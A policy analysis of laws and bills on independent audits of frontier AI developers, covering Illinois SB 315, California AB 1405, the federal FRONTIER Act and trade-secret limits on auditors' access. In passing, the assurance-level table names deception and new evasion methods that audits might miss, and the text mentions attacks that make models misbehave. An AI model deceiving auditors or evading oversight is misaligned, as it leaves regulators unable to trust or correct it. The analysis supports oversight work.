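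The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* is more optimistic. The campaign group compares AI auditors to accounting firms, which risk their reputations whenever they approve a company's books. It points to Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of Enron, an energy company that had committed fraud. But the risk to its reputation did not stop Andersen from approving those accounts. Missing money also eventually exposes an accounting fraud, whereas a flawed safety study may never be exposed if the model happens to be harmless.

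Another objection is that auditors have no settled standards to apply. Citizen Portal reports that Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" for this reason and warned that a registry without clear standards would "breed distrust". The Transparency Coalition supports the law but concedes that the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk is a voluntary one from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

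Bennett's objection is stronger against a mandate than against a registry. The registry at least makes auditors disclose which standards they use, so others can see how thin those standards are. Siegel-Singh thinks evaluators should go further and share their results, so other evaluators can judge the quality of the work. AB 1405 would allow that only if the parties agreed, since the report is part of a private engagement and the law has no publication rule.

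The most basic difficulty is that California has so far created a credential without requiring review. A developer with strong safety research can hire an IVO and advertise the result, while one that suspects its research is weak can decline review. Supporters can answer that the state needs competent auditors before it can sensibly require audits, and point to the EU, which imposed the legal duty first and has a shortage of notified bodies. Auditors may also find work under Illinois's mandate while California decides whether to require audits.

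## What must an auditor check under the Illinois law, and what may it see?

The Illinois law requires an auditor to check whether a large frontier developer has followed the state's rules on its safety framework, its published reports and its statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor may see any material it reasonably needs for this. The law does not require the auditor to judge whether the developer's safety research is sound, but checking the company's claims properly will sometimes require reading that research.

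The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of frontier AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Most of the Act follows California's SB 53. Another law-firm briefing, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), lists the audit among the few features Illinois added.

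The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. From then on, the developer must "annually retain" an auditor. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until well into 2028 or even 2029.

### Who may be the auditor

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring specialists. Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026) quotes a prediction that the work will go either to small specialist firms or to "your Deloittes and KPMGs". Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier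 AI* (2026) points out that traditional auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence from the developers.

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. The Act doesn't define "financial interest". Owning shares would surely count, but a large consulting contract with the developer is a less clear case.

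California's AB 1405 bars auditors from reviewing their own work and from seeking a job with the company during the audit. The Illinois law has neither rule. It also does not stop a developer from replacing an auditor whose findings it disliked, which is why Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors.

### Which duties the audit covers

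The audit tests "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10 of the Act. Summaries by Levi and colleagues and by the law firms Latham & Watkins and Cooley say more broadly that the auditor assesses compliance with the whole Act. But the duties to report safety incidents, file a disclosure statement with the state and protect whistleblowers are in other sections. If a company missed the 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident, the auditor would have to report that only if the company had also broken a promise in its framework.

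Section 10 contains the Illinois versions of SB 53's main duties: to publish, follow and annually review a frontier AI framework, to publish a transparency report with each new model, to send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using models internally, and not to mislead anyone about catastrophic risk or the framework.

Each of these can lead an auditor to the company's research, though none requires the research to be good. Among other things, the framework must describe how the company approaches outside assessment of risks and the internal use of its models. If a company promises in its framework that an outside expert will review the biology tests before every release, the auditor must check whether that happened. The auditor has almost nothing to check if the company promises only to "consider external input where useful".

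The auditor has more to check in the summaries. To tell whether a summary of a risk assessment is accurate, the auditor has to read the assessment itself. This check may be the Act's biggest improvement on SB 53 for internal use. California's disaster agency receives a similar summary, but nobody outside the company is required to compare it with the full assessment.

The ban on misleading statements gives an auditor the best legal basis for examining the quality of a study. As in SB 53, good faith excuses a statement only if the statement was also reasonable. To judge whether a confident public claim was reasonable, an auditor would have to look at the evidence the company had at the time.

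### Can an unsound study pass the audit?

An auditor could probably find a company compliant without examining the evidence behind its safety conclusions. For example, Anthropic counted a missing answer as a no in its survey on automated research. Suppose the company's framework had promised to assess whether a new model could replace an entry-level researcher. The auditor would find that Anthropic had made the assessment, reached a conclusion and published a summary, but might never read the individual survey responses.

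Even an auditor who opened them might not report the problem. The Act requires the auditor to assess whether the developer has "substantially complied" and to describe only "material deviations". A badly worded question or a miscounted answer in the study deviates from Section 10 only if the framework had promised a better method. The auditor could instead argue that the published conclusion was misleading, but METR agreed with that conclusion, so the auditor would face the same difficulty as a state lawyer under SB 53.

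Cooley takes a more demanding view of the audit, arguing that AI audits differ from familiar compliance exercises because companies have to substantiate judgements about model safety and show that their safeguards work. The Act gives this some support, since the framework must cover how the company reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before it releases a model. But the company only has to describe its approach and follow it, so an auditor can confirm that managers reviewed the safeguards without deciding whether they were right. Cooley seems to describe fairly what a conscientious auditor might do, but the statute requires less than that.

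Ninia Linero of TechNet, a trade group, objected that private auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations" about safety without national standards. The narrower audit is less open to that objection because it checks whether a company kept its promises rather than judging its science. But the company writes those promises, so the audit can only be as demanding as the company's framework.

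### What the auditor may see

The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. This wording should cover raw test results, transcripts or survey responses if the auditor needs them to check a published claim. Outside evaluators under the EU Code of Practice have no comparable right to a developer's records.

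The clause covers materials but doesn't mention interviews with staff or tests on the model. Most auditors would ask for interviews, and the developer could refuse. The auditor's report must describe the information it reviewed, so readers should at least be able to tell if the auditor interviewed no one.

The Act also doesn't specify who decides what is "reasonably necessary" if the auditor and the company disagree. The auditor has some leverage because the access rule is part of Section 10, so a company that withheld necessary records would be breaking the rules under audit. The auditor would have to report any material breach and could also refuse to sign.

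The developer may impose security conditions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. It may restrict note-taking and copying, stop the auditor from keeping or removing documents, and require the auditor to work on company premises and keep what it learns confidential. These conditions would hardly affect someone reading a policy document, but they could seriously hinder a research review, since nobody can recalculate the results of thousands of test runs from memory. The company could solve this by providing a secure on-site computer with the data and necessary software, much as Brundage and colleagues suggest, but the Act doesn't require it to.

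### What the report contains and who reads it

The auditor's report must have seven parts:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10;
- any material deviations, with an explanation of each and any recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the responsibility and power to carry out the rules;
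- a list of the people who worked on the audit;
- how the auditor manages conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people have;
- the audit's methodology and the nature of the information reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature certifying the results.

A reader could learn from the methodology part how deep the audit went, for example whether the auditor reran any of the company's tests or only confirmed that a document recording them existed.

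Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The developer makes the redactions itself, but only where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify them as far as those concerns permit. It must keep an unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

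State officials can request access to the report, but the Act lets the developer redact the same kinds of material from the version it shows them, so they may see no more than the public does. If the auditor criticised a biology test and the company blacked out the passage as a trade secret, the officials responsible for enforcing the law might never read the criticism.

Section 15 exempts from public-records requests "any unredacted version" of an audit report that the Agency or the Attorney General holds, along with any auditor's working papers they receive. Legislators evidently expected the state to sometimes hold unredacted reports, although the audit clause gives it no clear right to them. A company might hand one over voluntarily, or the Attorney General might obtain one in a lawsuit.

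The Attorney General could also use the exemption to argue for fuller access, because only redactions "necessary" to protect a secret are lawful, and a secret is fairly safe in a file that the public can't request. The company would reply that the Act expressly provides for redactions in the state's copy. No court has yet decided between these readings.

### The price of breaking the law

Only the Attorney General can enforce these duties, by suing for a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A large developer can face a penalty if it fails to have the audit done, breaks its own framework, makes a misleading statement or fails to publish a required document. An unfavourable audit does not by itself lead to a penalty, and the Act has no penalty for an auditor who signs a careless report.

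The penalties are small for companies of this size. A large frontier developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the penalty is at most about 0.2% of revenue for a first violation and 0.6% for a later one. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the $3 million maximum for a later violation is 0.015%. The EU could fine the same company up to 3% of its turnover for breaking the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

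The maximum first penalty is also close to the price of a serious audit, which Brundage and colleagues very loosely estimate at $1 million or more. A company that skipped its audit would therefore save little money, but it might want to avoid the findings. Cooley warns its clients that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. But a company that openly defied the law would probably lose more from damage to its reputation than from penalties, particularly if its competitors had published their reports.

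### How the audit clause changed

An earlier Illinois House bill, HB 3506, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, proposed an audit that came closer to the research. It would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for qualified outsiders to repeat them. The auditor would have reported clear breaches, "ambiguous compliance", and any part of the company's protocol that was too unclear to check. Companies would have gained little from vague promises, because the auditor would have had to identify them in a published report. The bill would also have let the Attorney General inspect unredacted versions of documents that developers published. None of these provisions is in the final Act.

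SB 315 began in January 2025 as a bill on predatory loans (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). On 11 May, Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the first *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), which replaced the bill's text with rules for frontier AI. Audits would have started in 2027, and auditors would have had to follow "best practices", but the amendment set no test of competence and no specific rule on financial interests. *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that John Curran, the Senate Republican leader, complained that nothing would stop his "next-door neighbor" from doing the audit.

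The second Illinois General Assembly *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed eight days later, addressed that complaint. It added the rules on competence, financial interests and payment, and expanded the report from four required parts to seven. It also gave companies more protection by delaying the audits to 2028 and allowing the security conditions. The report now had to include only material deviations, rather than "any identified instances of noncompliance" as in the first version. The amendment also removed the state's power to request a report with only the redactions that federal law required.

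Schweikert reports that these amendments drew on requests and recommendations from the state Agency, Senate Republicans, the nonprofit Secure AI and Anthropic, which would be subject to the audits. Her article does not attribute particular changes to anyone, so it is unclear who wanted the state to see less. The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 and the House passed it unanimously, according to Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

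OpenAI and Anthropic testified in favour of the bill, but much of the rest of the industry opposed it. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, lists NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress among the opponents. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups, called the audit an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers. The revenue threshold mostly addresses this objection, since a company with over $500 million in revenue can afford an auditor. Kudon replied that more companies will cross the threshold as the industry grows.

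Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, welcomed the bill but called it a low baseline and worried that modest standards could become the long-term norm.

### Audits without agreed standards

The final Act requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, the first phrase refers to the standards for auditing financial statements. Their principles on matters such as planning, independence and how much evidence an auditor needs would carry over to an AI audit, but they don't cover how to judge whether a test of a model's hacking ability was any good.

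Latham & Watkins suggests that firms with experience of SOC 2, a common audit of companies' security controls, might adapt to the new work. That experience would suit the part of the report on internal controls, but auditors would have to rely on "best practices", which are still forming, when reviewing the research itself. The Act doesn't assign anyone to write standards or accredit auditors. Illinois auditors may end up borrowing California's criteria for independent verification organizations, which a state agency must publish by May 2027.

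NetChoice, a trade association that includes technology companies, made the fullest criticism of the clause. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos (2026) testified that the bill would force developers to hire "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits against non-existent standards". She wanted legislators to remove the requirement, or at least to first commission a study of whether competent auditors and standards exist.

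Some of her testimony criticised a ban on releasing models that pose "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and a definition of child-safety risk, but neither is in the enacted law. Her point about standards is stronger, though it applies to some audit tasks more than others. An auditor can already compare a company's conduct with its published framework, much as auditors do in other fields. There is no agreed way to judge whether a safety study supports its conclusion, but the Act mostly doesn't require auditors to do that.

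Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to describe how much an audit can prove. Each level involves deeper access than the last. The costs are their rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor does | What it could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Tests one system from outside and reads selected documents, relying heavily on the company's word | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
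| AAL-2, moderate | Several months | Reruns a sample of internal evaluations, reads internal records and interviews staff | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Has full access to models and can examine any decision or process | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Uses several independent teams, surprise inspections and checks on hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

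The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult at the time of writing and AAL-4 as infeasible. It also acknowledges that AAL-1 would not count as an audit under some other fields' standards. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI developers, such as METR and Apollo Research, and so might gain from a larger market for audits, though the paper is open about what each level would miss.

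The Illinois audit doesn't fit neatly into any of these levels. It covers the company's controls as well as its models, which is more than AAL-1 offers, but it doesn't require the auditor to rerun anything. The paper's sample conclusion for AAL-2 is that the auditor "independently reproduced the company's internal capability evaluations" and that the company followed its procedure for approving the release. An Illinois auditor has to establish only something like the second claim.

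Brundage and colleagues also warn of "abstraction errors", in which an audit is right about the part it examined but wrong about the company's overall risk. For instance, an auditor might find that a company's public chatbot is well controlled and miss a riskier model that only its staff use. The Illinois law partly guards against this, because the framework must apply to all of the developer's frontier models and cover their internal use.

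### When a federal audit could replace it

Section 17 lets a developer comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the Agency has designated as equivalent, instead of the Illinois Act. The federal rules must match or exceed the Act's requirements on incident reporting and address catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way. They must also require independent third-party audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. The developer declares which federal rules it will follow, and breaking them then counts as a violation of the Illinois Act.

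The second amendment added the audit condition. In the first, a federal rule could replace only the section on incident reporting, so the rule did not need to include audits.

The federal audits must cover the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks and critical safety incident reporting", but the Illinois audit doesn't cover the section on incident reporting. Someone arguing that the Illinois audit should cover the whole Act could cite this difference as a sign of what legislators intended. But the words "this Section" in the audit clause are clearer and probably limit the audit to that section. The phrase "assessment of catastrophic risks" also suggests that a federal audit might have to examine the research more directly than the Illinois audit does.

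No federal rule seems to qualify at present. CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming* reports that there is no comprehensive federal framework, and that the White House accord six companies signed in September 2026 includes external audits only as a voluntary pledge. Under Section 17, a qualifying document must require audits, so a company could not avoid the Illinois audit by signing the accord. Pritzker has since called for federal requirements on AI risk assessment, testing and monitoring, and wants Congress to build on the state laws without overriding them.

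## Would the bills before Congress require more?

One bill, the FRONTIER Act in the House, would require more outside review than any state law. The largest developers would have to let a federally licensed assessor judge whether their safety work is adequate, even for models that only their own staff use. But Congress has not passed the bill, and one of its two lead sponsors is rewriting it.

### The live proposals

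The FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released on 4 June 2026. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, describes the draft's frontier rules. Section 111 would have required safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports. Section 112 would have required audits every six months by independent verification organizations (IVOs), licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department. Both sections would have expired after three years. Section 113 dealt with whistleblowers.

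On 23 July the sponsors introduced one part of the draft as a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), keeps the IVOs, drops the three-year limit and adds emergency orders to suspend a model. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reported in September that the bill had not advanced. All pending bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

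On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a new version of the bill, but not its text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would extend audits to recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop further AI with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Democrats won both chambers in November, which should help Trahan's version, but President Trump could still veto it.

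The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Energy Department, rather than private assessors, test the most advanced systems. A developer that refused to take part could not deploy its system.

The proposals compare as follows:

| | FRONTIER Act: annual audit | FRONTIER Act: IVO assessment | Great American AI Act draft | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act |
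|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it cover? | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Frontier developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Large frontier developers | Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| What does the reviewer examine? | Whether the developer followed its own framework | Whether the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, including for internal use | Compliance, and whether the framework, governance and monitoring are adequate | The AI system itself |
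| What access does the reviewer get? | Records, staff and systems | Unredacted records, staff and systems | "Sufficient access" to company materials | Code, training data, model weights and details of training |
| Who receives the result? | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy and sends it to officials | The Commerce Department and the developer at the same time; the public gets a redacted copy | CAISI, and state attorneys general who ask to receive reports | The Energy Department |
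| What follows a refusal? | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Up to $1 million per violation per day | A ban on deployment and at least $1 million per day |

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would give officials deep access to a model, but mainly to evaluate the model itself. Officials could ask for details of how a company trained its system, and might learn about some internal research that way. The bill's ban applies to deployment, so it would not stop a company from using an untested model internally.

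Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it covers only systems offered to others and excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". It would therefore not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which made the subject urgent, because that attack began during a test of an unreleased model. Ted Lieu, the bill's sponsor, is also drafting a separate bill on testing and auditing.

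### Who would face which review

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers. One tier would require any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish a transparency report with each new model and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but it involves no outside review.

Companies in the middle tier would also need a framework and an annual audit of whether they follow it. Much of this clause repeats the Illinois law word for word, but the federal auditor would have a right to "personnel" and "systems" as well as documents, so a company could not lawfully refuse reasonably necessary interviews. The federal audit would cover only the framework, however, and not the risk summaries and public statements that give an Illinois auditor reason to open the underlying studies.

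The top tier adds an audit by an IVO. A forum post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, estimates that this tier contains about five companies. The post also welcomes the end of a loophole in the June draft, whose thresholds counted only revenue and so exempted well-funded laboratories with nothing to sell. The FRONTIER Act closes this loophole only partly. Its transparency rules have no revenue threshold, but a laboratory that spent billions and earned less than $50 million over three years would still avoid the audit.

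The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover those models.

### How close an assessor would get to the research

The IVO would have to judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as safeguards good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. An assessor can hardly estimate those probabilities without examining the developer's evidence, so this review would be much closer to a research review than the Illinois audit is.

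An IVO reviewing Anthropic's survey on automated research could have demanded all 16 responses and interviewed the staff who gave them. It would have had reason to, because the survey supported a conclusion about risk. The rule explicitly covers internal use, so Anthropic could not have objected that the model's effect on its own research was private.

The bill does not require the IVO to rerun a developer's studies. The Commerce Department could order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate assessment findings", but "assessment" means the IVO's own review. A second assessor might therefore confirm the first one's reasoning without repeating the biology test they both relied on. The department must set minimum requirements for assessments, and could use them to make assessors rerun a sample of tests.

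Officials would see more than under the Illinois law. At least every six months, the IVO would send its report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time, so the company could not edit the official copy. The department and the US Attorney General could then ask for the unredacted report and its supporting materials. The company could impose security rules on the IVO only if the rules were narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the IVO would have to report any material limit on its access.

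The developer would still choose its IVO, which would put pressure on IVOs to be lenient. To counter this, the bill would require them to be independent of the AI industry. An IVO could also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. That would give IVOs a strong reason to put doubts in writing. But the bill would also protect them from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. This might attract more IVOs to a small market, but it would leave victims of a careless assessment with little recourse.

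It is less certain whether anyone could apply the standard well. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know are still notoriously difficult to build. Comparing benefits with risks is also a problem. A developer that expects its model to cure diseases could argue that even a substantial chance of catastrophe is acceptable, and the bill gives no method for testing that claim.

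### What happens after a bad assessment

A developer would have 14 days to tell its IVO how it planned to respond to any recommendations. The IVO would then give an opinion on whether the response was adequate, and the Commerce Department would receive that opinion. The bill would not itself require the developer to follow the recommendations, but the department would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. The developer would not need the IVO's approval before releasing a model.

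The stronger remedy is an emergency order, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that discovered such a risk would have to refer it within 72 hours. A provisional order would last at most 45 days and a final one 90 days, though the Secretary could renew a final order after a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per day, and wilful violations could lead to up to ten years in prison.

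These powers are aimed at dangerous models rather than poor research. If a study were so weak that nobody knew how dangerous a model was, the Secretary would struggle to show that the danger was imminent. The department could order another assessment, but the model could remain in use while the IVO carried it out.

### What would happen to the Illinois audit

A federal law can preempt, or displace, state laws on the same subject. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party review and incident reporting. A *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. This suggests that the sponsors meant to cover existing laws, though a state's lawyers might argue that "new"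 spares them. California's registry of auditors would probably survive because it regulates auditors rather than developers.

The largest companies would face a more demanding federal review instead of the Illinois audit. Companies in the middle tier would have that audit replaced by one that gives auditors better access but covers a narrower subject.

The bill could leave a gap because it delays the federal duties but not preemption. If it became law on 1 July 2027, Illinois could not enforce the audit duty due to start there in January 2028, and developers could wait until July 2028 to hire a federal auditor. The IVO assessments might start much later, because the deadline is at least a year after the department licenses the first IVO with room for a client. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) called the bill the strongest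 federal proposal to date but asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready.

The June draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development of" any AI model, though only for three years. Whitford (2026) reports in *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption* that the sponsors narrowed the clause after criticism. The narrower clause has no end date.

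Trahan's November summary would reverse much of this. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that the summary turns the clause into a federal floor, so state laws that protect people better than the bill would survive. The Illinois audit might qualify because it covers more of a company's conduct, but a company could argue that the federal system as a whole is more protective. Only the bill's text can settle how a court should make that comparison.

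### One national rule or many

Obernolte and Trahan argue that "risks created by AI don't stop at state lines", since companies build a system in one state and people use it in all 50. OpenAI's Chris Lehane argued in a blog post quoted by MLex that federal policymakers can set consistent standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive material. His argument is particularly relevant to research review because, if ten states each required a separate audit, ten teams might need access to a company's most dangerous test results, and there are few qualified assessors.

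The industry's economic argument is weaker. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that this figure depends on the association's own assumptions. The figure also covers state AI laws in general, so it is of little use for estimating the cost of a few similar laws on frontier models.

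Supporters of state rules reply that states have acted while Congress has not. The only law listed as enacted on Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) by August 2026 was a ban on sexually exploitative images. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, said the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned in a letter that technology companies would use the draft to get state measures struck down in court.

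State frontier AI laws still differ little, because New York and Illinois largely copied California and only Illinois requires an audit. The differences could grow, since Virginia and Connecticut are already studying outside review. A federal minimum that states could exceed seems the better compromise for safety research. Illinois already lets developers follow equivalent federal rules instead of its own, and if other states did the same, developers would avoid most duplicate audits. They would still risk facing stricter requirements in some states.

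The Trump administration has also tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, issued in December 2025, directed a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the Illinois audit duty stands unless a court or Congress overrides it.

### Review without a statute

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, provides for a government review of frontier models before release, but developers can decline to take part. MLex reports that critics object to the administration keeping the details private. Outsiders therefore have little way to tell whether officials read developers' own studies or only test the models.

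On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the National Law Review, it describes four layers of control:

- internal controls on a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls, monitoring and detection;
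- an independent committee of the board that oversees the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

The accord covers training as well as release, which is broader than the EU Code's duty to involve outside testers. But it has no legal force and sets no rules on the auditor's qualifications, independence, methods or access. A company doesn't have to publish the audit or send it to the government. A company might satisfy the accord whether its auditor reads every safety study or only confirms that a monitoring team exists.

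Some developers have promised evaluators closer contact. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could follow a study while staff were still designing it, and question a bad survey before anyone answered it. But the companies decide what "embedded" means, which has led to a dispute over how much access OpenAI's November agreements give.

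### When a company breaks a public promise

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can act against companies that deceive their customers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that the FTC might be able to punish companies that break public commitments such as the accord.

The FTC would have to identify a specific public claim and show that it was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their decisions. It could then order the company to stop the deception. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of this kind, but it can seek penalties if the company later breaks the order. It can also demand internal documents during an investigation, which might reveal a flawed safety study.

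The FTC could fairly easily act against a company that announced an outside audit and never hired an auditor. It would find it much harder to act against one whose auditor read very little, because the accord does not specify how much an auditor must read. The FTC would also have to show that customers cared about the promise, and the company could avoid future liability by openly withdrawing it. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, the state can penalise a large developer for breaking its published framework without proving that anyone was misled.

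Cato also points out that the accord does not specify who decides whether controls are "robust", whether a favourable audit protects a company from legal action, or what sanctions the government may use. Cato worries that this leaves the executive branch free to punish companies with little justification. The FTC would have no promise to enforce against a new developer that never signed.

### The UK

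The UK has no frontier AI bill before Parliament. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, but the government's update on AI policy a week earlier had listed no bill on frontier models.

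## Can a developer refuse because the material is a trade secret?

A developer usually cannot refuse on this ground if a law entitles the regulator or auditor to see the material. Trade-secret law mainly limits what they may do with it afterwards. The developer has a stronger case against publication, which American courts have sometimes blocked. Where no law gives outsiders access, the developer can refuse without giving a reason.

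### What makes safety research a trade secret

American federal law and the EU's Trade Secrets Directive (Directive 2016/943) use much the same test. Information is a trade secret if it isn't generally known, it has commercial value because of that, and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret.

Safety research can easily meet this test. An alignment study that compares several training methods would show a competitor which one worked. A list of attacks that defeat a developer's safeguards may have taken months of work, and a competitor could use it to strengthen its own model. But information doesn't have commercial value just because releasing it would embarrass the developer. The 16 responses to Anthropic's survey on automated research would probably have taught a competitor little about building a better model, so Anthropic would have had a weak claim to secrecy, however awkward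 the missing answer was.

The list of attacks is also dangerous, because anyone who obtained it could use it to make the model misbehave. Other material is dangerous but has little commercial value, such as a transcript in which a model explains how to grow a pathogen. Money can compensate a company for a lost commercial secret but can't undo an attack that a published transcript made possible, so danger is a better reason than commercial value for keeping research from the public. It is still a poor reason for withholding research from the officials who are supposed to prevent the attack, provided they can store it safely.

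### Safety data in the hands of the US government

The leading U.S. case, the Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), was about safety research. Companies had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) test data to register a pesticide for sale. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million producing its health, safety and environmental data. In 1978 Congress allowed the EPA to publish most data of this kind, even if publication revealed trade secrets, and to use one company's data when assessing a competitor's product. Monsanto sued under the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation.

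The Court agreed that a trade secret can be property. Whether publishing it would be a taking depended on what the law had led Monsanto to expect when it submitted the data:

- Before October 1972 the law did not mention the confidentiality of safety data, so Monsanto had no promise to rely on and publication would not be a taking.
- Between October 1972 and September 1978 companies could mark data as trade secrets and the law guaranteed confidentiality, so publication might be a taking.
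- From October 1978 companies knew that the EPA could publish the data, so those that still chose to apply for registration had no claim.

Even for the middle period, Monsanto could not stop the EPA and could only seek compensation afterwards. The Court also left Congress to decide how much disclosure the public needed to be sure a product was safe.

Lawmakers who may later want to publish AI safety research should therefore say so before they collect it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) does the reverse by promising to keep developers' summaries of their internal-use risk assessments confidential. If a later legislature published the old summaries, developers could compare their position to Monsanto's in the middle period.

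The pesticide law opened safety data to the public but generally protected manufacturing processes, which the EPA could reveal only when necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. An AI law could similarly require a developer to publish the results of a safety study but let it withhold the training method.

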